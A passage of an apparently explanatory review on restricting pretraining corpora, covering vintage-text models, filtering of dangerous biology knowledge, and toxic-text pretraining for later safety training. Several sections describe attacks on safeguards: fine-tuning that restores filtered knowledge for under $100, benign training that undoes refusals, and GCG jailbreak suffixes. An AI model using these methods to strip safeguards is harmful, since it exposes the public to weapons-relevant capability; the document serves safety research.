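Much longer reinforcement learning might get further by moving up one grade at a time, since the model can already solve some Grade 6 and 7 problems. The main reason to doubt this is that gains from extra attempts slowed by about 100 attempts per problem and had almost ended well before 1,024, which leaves very little correct Grade 8 work to build on. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reinforcement learning mostly strengthened reasoning the base model already had, but they leave open whether it can create new abilities.

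They acknowledge that a 5-billion-parameter model may be worse at learning from a prompt than the leading models. The failure of worked examples is therefore probably the finding least likely to hold in those models.

### Models trained only on old text

Another way to limit a corpus is to include only text from before a cutoff date. Some researchers do this to test forecasting methods on a model whose training data doesn't include the outcome. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of models with cutoff dates, including one with a separate model for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, whose versions have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Training such a model can also be a cheap hobby. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, describes training a 340-million-parameter model on pre-1900 text for about $80 in rented computing.

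In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a model with the same design and amount of computation on modern web text. Talkie performed about as well as the modern model on language understanding and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

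Some of Talkie's remaining weaknesses probably come from transcription errors, because software had to read all of its training text from scanned pages. In a controlled test, a model trained on machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie's weaknesses therefore don't reliably show how much a model loses when a subject is missing from its corpus.

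Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared Talkie with their own model, TypewriterLM, and several others in *A Language Model from 1913*. They used the school science test ARC-Easy and asked about historical events before and after each model's cutoff. In the table, a model counts as recalling an event if its answer shows knowledge that wasn't in the question, even if it gets the year wrong. The science scores are for base models, and the recall scores are for versions tuned to follow instructions.

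| Model | Parameters | Text up to | ARC-Easy | Events recalled before cutoff | Events recalled after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of Talkie's size, scored 77.4% on ARC-Easy. The *q0* ensemble scored 49% after training on 100 million tokens of web text, while TypewriterLM scored 43.3% after training on 54 billion tokens of old books. The teams may have scored the test differently, and *q0* used many models at once. Still, a corpus hundreds of times larger can prepare a model less well for a test if its subjects and style don't suit that test.

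Luo and colleagues tested the effect of style directly. They removed the questions that depended on modern knowledge from a test of common sense, then had Claude rewrite a sample of the rest in old-fashioned prose. Removing the modern questions hardly changed most models' scores, but changing the prose did. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A model trained on a carefully written corpus could likewise do worse when users don't write in the style of that corpus.

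Restricting a corpus to one period also doesn't make a model the best authority on that period. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. Talkie's base version was the best at assigning high probability to authentic period answers. But when models had to write their own answers about period knowledge, Talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. This isn't a controlled comparison, because Gemini is far more capable overall, but training on modern subjects evidently didn't stop it from learning about the past.

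### How later knowledge gets in

Keeping modern text out of an old corpus is difficult. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to detect anachronistic phrases, yet an early version of Talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The released model also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern text may get in because a document carries the wrong date or an old book has a modern introduction. Newer transcription software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

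Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about two events from after its cutoff, the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, through long-running publications that library records had dated by their first year. The standard GPT-1900 base model also contains some post-1900 data, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the page for a stricter version. Constantin discarded every document without a reliable date but still doesn't guarantee the cutoff.

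Post-training can also bring in modern influences. Levine and colleagues had Claude rate Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and at one stage an early version wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues avoided this by allowing only responses whose words came from a pre-1913 source document, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Their model, TypewriterLM, followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, which was trained on responses a modern model wrote freely.

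The leakage rates in the table are low partly because these models recall little of anything. After post-training, Talkie's recall of events before its cutoff rose from 8.8% to 53.3%, and its recall of later events rose from 0.3% to 0.9%. Post-training mostly taught the model to answer questions, and probably taught it few of these events. A test of whether a subject is missing from a model should therefore come after a serious attempt to draw the subject out, because a base model can fail to show most of what it has learned.

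### Can a model get past what it has read?

Python, a programming language from 1991, is a good test of whether Talkie can learn something entirely new. Levine and colleagues put example programs in the prompt and gave models trained on old text 100 attempts at each new problem. These models did far worse than models trained on the web, which contains plenty of code. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

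Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that Talkie understands inverse functions, but with so many attempts, a one-character change could also be a lucky guess. They also found slow, steady improvement with scale, unlike LittleLearner's results at Grade 8, so it is too early to conclude that larger models can't infer much beyond their corpus.

Further training had a much bigger effect than examples in a prompt. A developer known as ricdomolm fine-tuned Talkie on 100,000 records of an AI agent working through software tasks (*talkie-1930-coder*). It then solved 4.48% of 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The modern twin solved 5.75% after the same training. The twin solved 31, 23 and 23 tasks in its three runs (*talkie web coder*), compared with 16 to 23 in Talkie's five, so the difference may be partly chance. Both scores are low, and a harder course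 of training might separate the models more clearly. But a model first trained on almost nothing written since 1930 learned to fix some modern software, nearly as often as a model first trained on the web.

This is consistent with LittleLearner's failure because the training differed in amount and content. The settings on ricdomolm's page imply roughly a billion tokens of training, about twenty times as much as LittleLearner's instruction tuning, and all of it was about the missing subject.

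*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) tests an extreme case, models with no language pretraining. After massive fine-tuning on competition mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter model could write a coherent solution to a competition problem. But training on mathematics didn't carry over to code, or vice versa. Broad pretraining seems to make a new subject easier to learn, even when the pretraining data doesn't include that subject. In a small example of this, *Nothing from Something* (2026) found that pretraining on language helped models learn the concept of zero faster.

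Later training can therefore take a model beyond its pretraining corpus if it supplies enough text on the missing subject, which in effect adds to the corpus. It is much less clear whether a model can get far beyond everything it has read in both stages of training. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that models lack a way to form new explanatory hypotheses, using Einstein's general relativity as his example. Levine and colleagues would like to test such ideas by checking whether a model with an early cutoff can arrive at later inventions and discoveries. Today's models trained on old text are too small, and their training text too poorly transcribed, for a fair test, so their failures are weak evidence of what a leading model could infer.

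### Why the same boundary limits usefulness and misuse

If a model can't handle subjects left out of its corpus, its developers have to anticipate every subject its users will need, which is hard for a general assistant. Including a subject also isn't enough to make the model good at it. LittleLearner's 5-billion-parameter chat version solves 31.4% of elementary mathematics problems on the first attempt, according to its model page. It solves 78.7% at least once in 64 attempts, but that doesn't help a child who needs one reliable answer.

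The same limit is attractive for safety because no prompt can draw out knowledge a model doesn't have. LittleLearner's gap at Grade 8 persisted with a larger model, with worked examples and after a short course of reinforcement learning. The results may be different for dangerous subjects than for school mathematics, so developers need separate evidence for those.

If a model generalised well enough to work out Grade 8 mathematics from Grade 5 material, a small corpus would be far more useful, but leaving a subject out would be a much weaker safeguard. LittleLearner's partial success in Grades 6 and 7 suggests that developers may have to leave out neighbouring subjects too, including some that users need, to keep a model from inferring the excluded one. They would probably have to leave out more as models got better at inferring what was missing.

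Leaving a subject out of the corpus protects least against someone who can supply the missing material. Talkie's coding results suggest that a person with the model's weights and enough text on a subject can add it at a fraction of the cost of pretraining. If a company keeps its weights private, the greater worry may be a capable model with a search engine, which could find the missing material and read it in its prompt. LittleLearner learned almost nothing from material in its prompt, but larger models are much better at using what they have just read, so its result is weak evidence that they would be safe.

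## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of the corpus keep it out of the model?

LittleLearner never learned Grade 8 mathematics, but nobody had much reason to teach it to the model. When the subject is dangerous, some people will try to put the missing knowledge back. Several teams have therefore removed a sensitive subject from a pretraining corpus, trained models on the rest, and measured how hard the knowledge was to restore. They used web text and biological databases, and none used a commissioned corpus. Their results are still relevant to commissioned corpora, because it should make little difference to a model whether a filter removed a subject or nobody wrote about it.

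### Removing one subject from a web corpus

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to build open-weight models that lacked the biological knowledge someone might use to make a weapon. As a stand-in for dangerous material, they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Experts wrote its questions about fairly harmless knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous kind.

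The filter had two stages. In the first, a Llama model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the test's subjects, and a program flagged every document in the corpus that contained at least two of these terms. This search took very little computation, and it let 91.58% of the pretraining documents through. But terms such as "pathogen" also appear in harmless text, so in the second stage a small classifier estimated whether each flagged document really belonged to the unwanted subject. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the language model.

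The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a short final stage that used higher-quality text. A weaker version ran the classifier on the flagged documents in the final stage, and the share removed there fell to 4.96%. The classifier therefore classed nearly half of the documents flagged in that stage as harmless.

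O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For the models trained on filtered data, they repeated some documents to make up for the removed text.

Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that presents each option separately and counts the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model, though models with the best post-training safeguards scored lower still.

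The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense and reading, and on a general exam with the biology subjects removed. These results support the claim that filtering out one subject needn't damage unrelated abilities, but they don't show whether the models knew as much ordinary biology as the unfiltered one.

None of these models was very capable. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, and never turned the models into chat assistants. A multiple-choice test can show that a model knows certain facts, but not that it could help someone carry out a laboratory project.

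### Trying to put the knowledge back

Filtering performed best when O'Brien and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the subject for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Most earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activations when it processes harmful text.

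Fine-tuning the models on unrelated Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' scores on the biology test unchanged, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights, where benign fine-tuning can revive it. Unrelated text can't restore knowledge that a model never learned. This is some of the best evidence so far for controlling pretraining data.

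A deliberate attacker is harder to stop. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think getting good training text would be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover several subjects at a fairly harmless level. A set of dangerous documents might be harder to assemble, although nobody knows how good it would have to be.

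The team also tried replacing the missing text with false text. They had Claude rewrite the scientific documents to include errors, then added the results to the last stage of training. This helped very little, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models picked up enough vocabulary to guess better on the test, and that thousands of documents with unrelated errors didn't give the models a coherent false belief.

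### Anthropic's more cautious filter

Anthropic ran a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried six kinds of classifier, from a list of suspicious names to a version of Claude that judged each document against written rules. They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they used models to write harmful and harmless examples.

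Claude was the most accurate on the invented test documents but cost too much to run on a whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with a much smaller model that had scored nearly as well. They also had Claude check the documents the small model flagged, which should have made the filter more precise, but the model trained on the resulting corpus scored slightly higher on the harmful-knowledge test than one trained without filtering. They think the test documents may have differed too much from real web pages. If so, a developer can test filters carefully, still choose the wrong one, and find out only after paying for a pretraining run.

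The best filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so this removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. At that setting, scores on general knowledge, code and ordinary prose didn't drop significantly. Removing more documents would have reduced harmful knowledge further, but performance on benign chemistry and biology was the first to decline when the filter removed too much.

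This effect is much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because Chen and colleagues at Anthropic chose a threshold that preserved the model's other abilities, whereas O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The unfiltered Anthropic model also scored less than nine points above guessing, so its score had little room to fall. Chen and colleagues left testing against fine-tuning attacks to future work.

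### Filtering single words instead of documents

A filter that keeps or drops whole documents can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless document, and models can learn from very little text. GPT-2's training text was meant to be in English, but the model picked up some basic French from scattered French phrases in it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) mentions this as a reason to filter individual tokens.

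The experiments used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, the subject closest to it. In one method, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

Labelling the tokens was the difficult part, since a word like "virus" might refer to an infection or to malicious software. Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a larger model's activations into recognisable features. In a sample of text, they marked the tokens that strongly activated the medical features, then trained a small classifier on those labels and used it to label the whole corpus. When they compared filters of different strictness, token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering, with less damage to biology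 ability.

The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no noticeable effect on subjects less related to medicine.

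Restoring the lost ability by fine-tuning took 13 times as many tokens after placeholder filtering as after a leading method of removing knowledge in post-training. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The two studies used different measures and compared filtering with different safeguards. Medicine is also a much broader subject that comes up across the web, so removing whole documents probably left many medical sentences behind.

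### Does filtering work better in larger models?

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. This is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger than any in these studies. However, the filtered models also got better at medical text as they grew, only more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A filter could therefore become more effective by this measure while each new generation of filtered models still knew more than the last. Safety depends on whether a model knows enough to be dangerous, and comparing it with an otherwise identical unfiltered model doesn't measure that.

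Larger models may also learn more from the text a filter misses. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but only up to some size, after which it becomes less effective because a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from a few examples. Their experiments did not include models large enough to show whether this happens.

They tested the effect of mistakes by deliberately mislabelling some tokens. When the classifier was fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, because the filter then removed nearly all of the medical text along with some of everything else. Larger models could recover much of the harmless knowledge from what remained, but stricter filters still lowered performance overall.

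### Protein models and the cost of undoing a filter

Developers of biological AI models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of sentences, rely on filtering more than chatbot developers do. *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering as the default safeguard for models of genetic sequences. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Anyone can download and modify Evo 2, as Wei, Siegel and Henderson point out in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, so its developers can't depend on monitoring its use.

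Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested how well this safeguard lasts in protein language models (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, October 2026). They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict hidden parts of proteins, much as a language model predicts words. For each size, they trained one model on a full database and others on versions with some or all of the viral proteins removed.

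Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on others. On the harder task of estimating how mutations affect a protein, increasing model size improved the largest filtered model only 36% as much as it improved its unfiltered counterpart for viral proteins, compared with 99% as much for non-viral ones. Most of the damage was in one family of viruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best. For several other families, the team found almost no effect on the mutation task.

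Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. This restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in rented computing, even for the largest model. They concluded that filtering was moderately effective but not durable.

That sounds like the opposite of what O'Brien and colleagues found, but the numbers are surprisingly close.

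| | Language models | Protein models |
|---|---|---|
| Study | O'Brien and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
| Parameters in the largest model | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | 315 billion |
| Fine-tuning on the missing subject | 305 million tokens | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning as a share of pretraining | 0.06% | Up to 0.4% |
| Cost of computing | About $50 | $47–79 |
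| Text or sequences needed | Part of a project that cost over $200,000 | Mostly public |

The $50 figure is an estimate by Maiwald and colleagues, who calculate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. The protein models took more fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, than O'Brien and colleagues tried.

The two studies differ mainly in what they compared filtering with. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with post-training safeguards, which are very easy to remove, while Maiwald and colleagues compared it with what an attacker could afford. Filtering can be ten times harder to undo than those safeguards and still cost an attacker very little money to undo.

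How long filtering keeps knowledge out of a model depends more on how easily someone can get the missing data than on the price of computing. Most viral protein sequences are already in public databases, so anyone who wants to restore them to the model can download the data the developer removed. Good explanations of a dangerous laboratory technique may be much harder to find, or may never have been written down. Filtering should therefore protect best against scarce knowledge and least against subjects covered in any university library.

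Harmless fine-tuning also had different effects in the two studies. Wikipedia articles did not help the filtered language models. But when Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on measured effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, its performance on viral proteins improved considerably, though it stayed well below that of an unfiltered model given the same training. The mutation data were more closely related to the missing ability than Wikipedia is to virology, because they trained the model on the same task used to test it. A filter may therefore be less secure when an attacker can train the model in the same skill using permitted material.

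Some results were encouraging. When the team removed only certain viral families, the effect was mostly limited to those families, so the models weren't simply working out the missing sequences from related ones. Restoring performance also took more training in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. But the share of pretraining needed to undo the filter rose with size in their protein models and fell in Rathi and Radford's language models, so it's too early to count on this.

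An attacker needs some technical skill to fine-tune a model, as well as money to pay for computing, but the skill barrier is probably getting weaker. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI coding agents could help people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models, and says filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

### What developers do now

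Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies already do some basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. But when O'Brien and colleagues looked at developers' public statements in 2025, none explained precisely what had been removed, how much, or how the developer had checked the result. According to UK AISI, the public still doesn't know how effective such safeguards are or how companies evaluate them.

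Filtering seems to have failed for at least one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, according to a study cited by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They suspect that details of the method matter a lot, but it is hard to say which ones because developers often don't report how much text they filtered or how much computation they used to do it.

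Refusals still get more attention than gaps in a model's knowledge. The summary of *Beam Model Technical Report*, on an open-weight model released in late 2026, highlights that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those figures measure how Beam behaves before anyone tampers with it, so they don't show what it would know after someone had trained the refusals away.

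Expert reviews generally support filtering as one safeguard among several. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call it effective against some unwanted capabilities and promising for open-weight models. They also conclude that it seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, which fits the distinction between what a model knows and what it tends to do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

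Companies could take the modest step of sharing their filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests this for material such as bioweapon protocols and child sexual abuse images, since no developer gains anything from training on them. Sharing would also spread the cost of getting the filters right. The same document warns that experiments with pretraining data are expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results.

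### What a model loses along with the danger

Dangerous knowledge is often useful. WMDP-Bio's subjects include the use of modified viruses to carry genes into cells, which is important in gene therapy. A model that knows nothing about how diseases spread would be little help to a vaccine researcher or a public health department. Computer security may be even harder, because people need to understand attacks to defend against them. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can separate the two.

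Companies that keep their weights private can reduce this loss by offering different models to different people. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, and they expect a developer could add the removed text back without retraining from scratch. Researchers are also experimenting with confining a dangerous subject to a separate part of the network, which a developer could delete from the public version. Neither approach solves the problem for open-weight models, because a developer can't release the complete version to doctors without releasing it to everyone.

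Filters also make mistakes. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 47 billion tokens, if the documents it removed were of average length. That is nearly fifty times as much text as a rich developer could commission, and many of the documents were probably harmless. Filters can also miss harmful text in languages their makers didn't test, and the same page might be harmful in one context and useful in another.

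A commissioned corpus would avoid many of these errors, because editors would choose what to include instead of searching billions of web pages for what to remove. Synthetic text is riskier because the model that generates it could reproduce dangerous information from its own training data, so the developer would still need a filter.

### When the model can look things up

Even a perfect filter on the training corpus can't keep dangerous information out of the text a model is given later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the supplied text, so combining it with filtering gave better protection. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned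 the models and supplied the text.

That is a serious weakness in any system that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search engine could find the information without the model, so the model may add little. Their reply is reasonable for a single fact but less reassuring for a capable agent, which could read hundreds of papers, compare them and explain the difficult parts to someone who couldn't have understood them alone.

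The experiment doesn't show that a filtered model could do this. The team designed the questions so that anyone could answer them after reading the summary, so they test reading more than expertise. LittleLearner failed to learn from worked examples, which suggests that a missing fact may be much easier to supply than a missing skill. If so, filtering would still make it harder for a model to help with a long project. Nobody has tested this with a leading model that was trained without a dangerous subject but has access to a search engine.

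Filtering may also make misuse easier to notice. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without background knowledge has to do more of its reasoning about a dangerous subject in writing, which gives automated monitors more chances to catch misuse. This only helps when the developer runs the model, because someone who has downloaded the weights can turn the monitor off.

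## Does a model that has never seen harmful text recognise and refuse harm?

A model can't supply rare knowledge it lacks, but most harmful requests don't require rare knowledge. Any model that writes fluent English can write a threat, a racist joke or a letter that cheats a pensioner out of her savings. To refuse such requests, a model has to recognise what the user wants. It isn't obvious that it can learn to recognise and refuse them from a corpus with no examples of harm.

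In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of the training data made models produce less of it but also made them worse at identifying it. The same filtering also lowered scores on most kinds of question answering, according to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

Developers still filter pretraining data, then rely on post-training for the remaining safety work. *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data before pretraining, then training a separate copy of the model on safety data and merging what it had learned into the final version. If filtering makes the later safety training less effective, the two steps partly work against each other.

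### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues tested whether a model trained on more toxic text is easier to make polite afterwards. They started from the theory that a network represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its activations. Steering pushes the activations along such a direction. A network usually has to store more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Pushing against one feature therefore disturbs any others that point partly the same way.

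They measured this overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. For feature *i*, it is

*Eᵢ* = max |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|, taken over all other features *j*

Each *v* is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to every other feature, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. The formula uses absolute values because features pointing in opposite directions interfere as much as those pointing the same way.

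Three features spread evenly in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move closer together, they become more entangled, while the third can become less entangled. In any arrangement of *N* features in *M* dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)) or more.

In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues trained a tiny four-dimensional network on sequences from three artificial sources. Each source produced four distinct sequences, giving 12 features in total, and the lower limit on their entanglement was 0.43. Average entanglement was much higher, at about 0.8, for features the network saw often. When one source supplied less data than the others, its features were even more entangled. Adding data from that source reduced their entanglement sharply, towards 0.8.

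By analogy, toxicity would be badly entangled with other features in a model that has rarely read toxic text, and steering against it would damage the model's other abilities. A four-dimensional network is a very loose analogy for a language model, so the team then trained actual language models.

The researchers used the design of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Every model got the same amount of clean text, and 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points. The corpora ranged from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

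The models got steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan text rose. Li and colleagues also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers that try to tell toxic from harmless text using only the model's activations. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none. But probes reached high accuracy on more parts of the network, which matters because the steering method uses only the 30 most useful parts. Average scores on eight general tests stayed between 51% and 52% throughout.

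The next table shows how toxic the models' own writing was. An automatic detector rated their continuations from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model.

| Pretraining text | Later treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
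| Clean | Instruction to be polite | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Instruction to be polite | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
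| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering cut the 4chan-trained model's ToxiGen score by two thirds but barely improved the clean model's score.

The same steering strength doesn't damage both models equally, so it is fairer to compare settings with similar loss. With weak steering, the two models' losses are close, at 2.65 and 2.63. But medium steering of the 4chan model gives about the same loss as strong steering of the clean one. When those two settings are compared, the 4chan model still does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8, where lower is better), while the clean model does slightly better on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen texts, and if the steering used the same probes, that could explain why the 4chan model's advantage is so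 much larger on ToxiGen.

The best score in the table, 2.6, is the least useful because it came from strong steering, which raised the model's loss by 0.61. That is equivalent to the probability of the correct token falling by nearly half on average. Cutting a corpus from 10 trillion tokens to 100 billion would raise loss by only 0.16, according to the scaling law fitted to DeepMind's experiments.

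### Which kinds of post-training benefited?

Few developers steer their products in this way, so it matters whether the 4chan text also helps ordinary post-training. It hardly helped supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses. After fine-tuning, the clean model scored 39.3 on ToxiGen and the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 37.6.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, benefited much more. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 and the 4chan model 27.5, with almost the same loss. On RealToxicityPrompts they scored 29.7 and 13.0. DPO and steering both depend on contrasting better and worse text, which may be why a clearer internal concept of toxicity helped them more than it helped supervised fine-tuning.

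Under steering, toxicity was lowest for the model whose training data was 10% 4chan text. It rose again with larger shares but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues chose the 10% model for their main comparison because it had done best, so the comparison probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

They also tried a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method, GCG, automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of requests with the clean model and 82% with the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The steered models differed by only 15 requests out of 200, which could be chance, and the 4chan model was also more damaged.

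This is good evidence that pretraining a small model on too little toxic text can keep some kinds of later training from working well, but much weaker evidence that developers should stop filtering. C4 is not perfectly clean, so even the "clean" model was probably trained on some abuse, and 10% is far more 4chan than any normal corpus contains. The experiment also doesn't compare ordinary web text with the same text minus its worst pages, which is the choice most developers face.

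The approach also looks risky for open-weight models. Steering is applied while a model runs, so someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out and use the model that scores 49.5 instead of the one that scores 41.4. DPO changes the weights, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether its benefits persist after benign fine-tuning.

### Training only on harmless text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried something closer to a deliberately harmless corpus. They scored each document from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), then trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on all the documents and another only on those that scored 0. Both models then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusals.

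The team wanted to know how well refusals would last, so they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and then sent them harmful requests. Maini and colleagues give attack success rates for the model trained on everything at each stage:

| Stage | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% |
| After post-training | 1.6% |
| After mathematics training | 38.8% |

Brief training on harmless mathematics undid nearly all the safety training. The safe-only model's rate after mathematics training was 43.8%, so leaving out the harmful text made the result slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Models did better than either of these when the corpus also contained examples of refusals and harmful pages that another model had rewritten.

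A later experiment seems to support this. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They trained one only on safe text and added rewritten pages and refusals to the training data for the others, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of training. The safe-only base model was the least safe under ordinary text generation.

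But the team didn't train a model on unfiltered text for comparison, so their result shows that adding rewritten pages and refusals to safe text helps, not that removing harmful text hurts. It also isn't an independent replication, because the two papers share most of their authors, the model design and much of the data.

The test for base models also favours a corpus with refusals in it. The testers give the model the beginning of a harmful text and check whether it continues. Nothing in its training teaches a base model to stop unless the corpus contains examples of someone stopping.

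### Could something else explain the safe-only results?

In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, the safe-only model was about as capable as the model trained on everything, averaging 42.7% across nine tests of ability compared with 42.8%. The results of the later experiment are less clear. The safe-only model answered 6.0% of a set of trivia questions correctly, while the model whose training included rewritten pages from the start answered 12.7%.

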